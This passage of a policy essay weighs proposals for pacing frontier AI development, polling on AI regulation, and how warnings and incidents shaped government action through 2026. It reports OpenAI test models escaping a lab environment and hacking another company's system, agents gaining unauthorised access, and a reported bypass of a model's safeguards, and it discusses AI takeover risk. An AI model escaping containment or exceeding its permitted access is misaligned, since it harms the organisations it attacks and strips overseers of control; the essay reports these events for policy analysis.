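| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
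|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Even 126 days is about a third of a year, and Amodei hoped for one or two years. The gain is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

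These calculations measure only delay. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment, and a hundred people working on those problems might reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Better protection for the weights would also reduce how much of the American lead could be lost to theft. Nobody has estimated those benefits, and they could easily be worth more than a three-day delay.

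### Stronger ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests firmer rules that the US government could apply on its own. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which officials could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

A longer-lasting rule would require, for example, 70% of a company's compute to go to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for building better models. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. It could still use that share to improve its products, but it would pay the full cost of work that benefits its competitors. Auditors inside the company would check the division of compute.

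The same document considers a waiting period of nine months, at least three times as long as Amodei's. It also considers a cap on risk, under which outside assessors might allow each of three companies an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1% per month. The Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models below a certain perplexity until people could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other methods, partly because a developer could cheat. For instance, a model that never used the letter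 Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

A company could also slow down without an agreement. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than defining one for the whole industry. Irving doubts that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom do. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is a small, partial trial of pausing first. It is too early to say whether anyone will follow.

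### A year or two, or many years

Amodei and the AI Futures Project agree on much of what a law should contain, but disagree about how much time humanity needs, and therefore about whether it can get that time without China's cooperation.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

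If China kept its present speed, an extra year would use up the whole American lead even by his highest estimate, and two years would put China well ahead. He therefore needs to slow China down too, partly through export controls. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would hold China back, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. Parrack argues that because the US has more compute, a slowdown would weaken its position less than a lead of a few months suggests. Together, these factors might let the US take an extra year without losing its lead.

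Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for researchers to learn how to align a superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead is nearly that long, so the United States would probably need a deal with China, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

Neither side can prove its estimate of how long alignment takes, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Amodei does not say how small "very small" is, or which alignment problems he expects a year to solve. The time alignment takes determines how large a process has to be. If Amodei is right, an American law that binds a handful of companies might cover nearly everyone who matters at first, and Congress could pass it without China's consent. If Lifland is right, the same law would use up the American lead without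 solving the problem, unless negotiators reached an agreement with China before the lead ran out.

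## Whether polls, warnings and incidents moved governments

Amodei's law and Lifland's deal with China both need politicians to support them. In 2022 Critch expected AI companies to win over influential doubters by showing them surprising capabilities. A commenter under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* called this expectation the biggest crux of the dispute, because people who favour pivotal acts mostly doubt that anyone can persuade the world's institutions to act. The commenter wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Companies have since shown the public many capabilities, mostly through product releases and occasionally through incidents in which they lost control of their products.

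### What people tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. AI was developing too fast in the United States according to 64% of them, and too slowly according to 8% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

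Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a pause, especially if it has downsides. The figure also varies between polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

Answers about regulation are more consistent, even across pollsters with different political ties. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40% considered it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% considered it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation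 as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In a University of Pennsylvania survey the same month, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done "too little" (Weingarten, *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*, 2026).

The parties agree less about the danger itself. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

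Older surveys from other countries found similar results. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in Britain and found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that risked serious harm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. These questions were about rules in general, and someone who wanted only rules against fake videos would answer yes to most of them.

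### A popular cause with a low priority

Navigator Research also asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes. More people chose healthcare (41%), employment and the wider economy (44%), or rising prices (61%).

Most of that rise came in the two months after August. Over the whole ten months, the share of people who wanted more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. The warnings and incidents of 2026 seem to have made people care more about a view that most of them already held.

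AI remained a secondary issue at the midterm elections in November. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI datacentre in their community. Such local opposition may help explain how AI could contribute to the Democrats' victory while ranking so low nationally, since it can decide votes in places where datacentres are planned. But a politician can satisfy those voters by moving the datacentre or changing who pays for its electricity, without limiting what anyone trains in it.

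Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they trusted most, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% an international organisation and 21% AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. These results show weak support for a treaty that depends on international inspectors, although Gallup's research with SCSP, an American think tank, found that majorities favoured independent testing and multilateral cooperation.

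In the United Nations' 2026 consultation, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues add that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the consultation is poor evidence of world opinion, but it is better evidence of what governments want because they were stating their own priorities.

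### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory paused.

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had more effect. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later, the British government announced the summit it later held at Bletchley. In a speech shortly before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in full, but added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

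Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press what had alarmed the president about AI. Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and learned how software can clone a voice. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, so at least one of the things that influenced him was fictional. Biden then signed an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs.

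Leaders outside the industry saw what AI could do, became worried, and in one case imposed a binding duty on developers. This is the closest match to what Critch predicted, but the duty only required developers to report, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

### Why the alarm faded in 2025

By 2025 people could use far better AI systems, but governments did less about catastrophic risk. One reason is that demonstrating AI's power also shows what a country could gain from it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many American politicians concluded that the United States needed to move faster.

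In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, and that the AI had carried out most of the operation. Such evidence might have persuaded doubters. Four weeks later, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. The two events may be unrelated, but the disclosure clearly did not prompt governments to regulate quickly.

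### From Mythos to the employees' letter

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The June order on early access followed, and it covered models based on their hacking ability.

The July incident was more alarming because nobody had asked for the attack. OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC7. About a week later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier*.

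The letter's signatories asked for American support for an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. CNN overstated this request, reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI development. The signatories argued that society may need more time, that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down, and that the tools for slowing everyone down don't yet exist. The letter doesn't mention the escape, but Altman linked the escape to pacing on the day the letter appeared, saying that the models that broke out raised long-term questions and that companies might have to pace development.

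These employees build the systems, so they are not the outsiders Critch had in mind. Their letter could still help persuade outsiders, because engineers who ask for limits on their own work are harder to dismiss than campaigners. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another laboratory, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A company that privately wants a slowdown can act more confidently once it knows its rivals' chief scientists want the option too.

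The table compares the main warnings and incidents with what governments did next.

| Warning or incident | Later government action | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | British summit, announced in June and held in November | Sunak quoted the statement |
| Fake images and cloned voices, 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 | Reed said they had alarmed the president |
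| State-sponsored hacking with Anthropic's tool, November 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None, and the order pointed the other way |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Order on early access, June 2026 | Timing, and the order's focus on hacking |
| A reported way past Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Export order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Lutnick said he feared espionage and cyberattacks |
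| OpenAI's escaped models and the employees' letter, July 2026 | Voluntary American tests in August, and the US-China incident channel in September | Timing |
| Unauthorised access by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, summer 2026 | European threat to recall models, September 2026 | A Commission spokesman was responding to the incidents |

In four of the seven cases, officials themselves linked their action to a poll, warning or incident. Two of those actions, Biden's order and Lutnick's, bound a developer, but Trump revoked Biden's order and Lutnick lifted his own after 18 days. The links that rest on timing are weaker, because by 2026 almost any government action came after an alarming AI story. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI risk before the July incident, so they might have set up the channel without it.

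### Trump's change of tone

President Trump is the most important test of Critch's claim because he began as a doubter and has authority over most of the leading developers. On 14 September 2026, nearly eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the escape, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

Within two weeks, Trump's government had agreed with China to set up the incident channel. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements"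 needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The July incident alone probably doesn't explain Trump's change of position, since he was still calling the danger a hoax in September. That autumn, Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and AI rose as an issue in the polls before an election that Trump's party lost. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Trump has not publicly said which of these influenced him.

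By the test set out at the start, about half of Critch's claim holds for Trump. Trump, a powerful doubter, has accepted that AI needs some limits, but he hasn't backed a rule that would bind developers. "Guardrails" can mean anything from a telephone line to a ban on training, and so far he has agreed only to measures at the weaker end of that range.

### Lobbying, election money and China

A large majority with mild feelings often loses to a small group with a lot at stake. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. The report also notes that France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on foundation models in the EU's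 AI Act because they feared for their own companies' competitiveness.

American companies spend on elections too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

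Money's effect on a vote is hard to measure. In the clearest recent case of influence, calls from David Sacks and industry figures led the White House to cancel its signing ceremony in May 2026. If Congress takes up Amodei's proposals, legislators will probably hear from the same people.

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have bent a regulator or a rule to serve themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company asks for rules that newcomers would struggle to afford. But Amodei's plan would also let officials block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company is unlikely to want from a regulator it has captured. The charge can also apply when a government doesn't act, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. It is better to judge a proposal by who would write the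 standard, who would check it, and whether a small company that builds nothing dangerous would have to comply.

Fear of China probably does more than money to hold back binding rules. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain the advantage. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The verification schemes that release only hashes are meant to overcome China's objection, but they do not give the United States a reason to sign a treaty.

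### Writing the treaty before the crisis

Another commenter under Critch's April essay argued instead that an unexpected shock "won't make existing political actors smarter" but may change their priorities. Someone who had met the officials, built the factories and designed the trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly.

Wilkinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that binding global rules are close to impossible at present because the main countries and companies want different things, and that better summits can't change this but a crisis might. If AI failures froze financial markets, or people lost control of an AI system, inaction could briefly become worse than cooperation, and governments that normally block agreements would find it harder to do so. The opportunity would be short, and governments in a hurry mostly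 use institutions and plans that already exist, so these have to be prepared before the crisis.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol as an example of a text that was ready in time. The United States had a full draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons years before other countries accepted the idea in 2016, which made agreement faster. For AI, they want states to settle the core duties, the language and the general approach to enforcement now, and to leave the hardest disputes for later. The text would be modular, so governments could pick the parts that fit the crisis. They also want safety institutes to have formal emergency powers and governments to define in advance what would trigger them.

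MIRI's treaty and Plan A already provide drafts, but no government has negotiated either. Drafts by researchers can save lawyers some time, but they don't show what China would accept, which takes longer to find out.

Three case studies support the argument, with mixed results:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to lasting international rules on bank capital and a stronger oversight body. It hurt all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to respond.
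- The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.
- COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and built little that would help with a similar threat.

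Only the financial crisis produced strong international rules. Three chosen cases can't give a success rate, but they suggest which kinds of crisis help produce such rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to help most when its cause is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, experts are respected and an existing body can coordinate the response. OpenAI's July incident lacked at least two of these conditions, equal harm and an existing coordinating body, so its modest results roughly fit their account.

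The response to Chernobyl shows that how quickly governments agree can depend on what they are agreeing to. The accident happened in April 1986, and by September countries had adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. They did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. The US-China incident channel resembles the notification convention. Limits on training would be more like the safety convention, and an eight-year wait for them would be very long given how fast AI develops.

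### If the first crisis is too large, or teaches the wrong lesson

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". Its most serious weakness is that it needs a disaster big enough to change governments' minds but small enough to leave them in place. If one unrestrained AI is enough to cause a global catastrophe, the first severe crisis could be that catastrophe. The UN panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late applies especially here. The gap between an alarming incident and a fatal one may also shrink as models become more capable, in which case each year of waiting makes a useful warning less likely.

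A crisis can also produce bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans argued for years about the surveillance it allowed. Governments also tend to regulate the danger they have just seen, as the June 2026 order did with hacking. Drafting rules before a crisis partly addresses this problem, because people can then consider dangers that haven't made the news.

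Preparation helps less with working out who is to blame. If an AI built in one country did great damage in another, the second country might treat it as an attack, and the leaders best placed to agree on limits would then have the most reason to speed up AI development. Investigators would need to find out quickly whether somebody had ordered it or the AI had acted alone. The United States and China could use their new channel to tell each other which it was, but that would help only if each believed the other.
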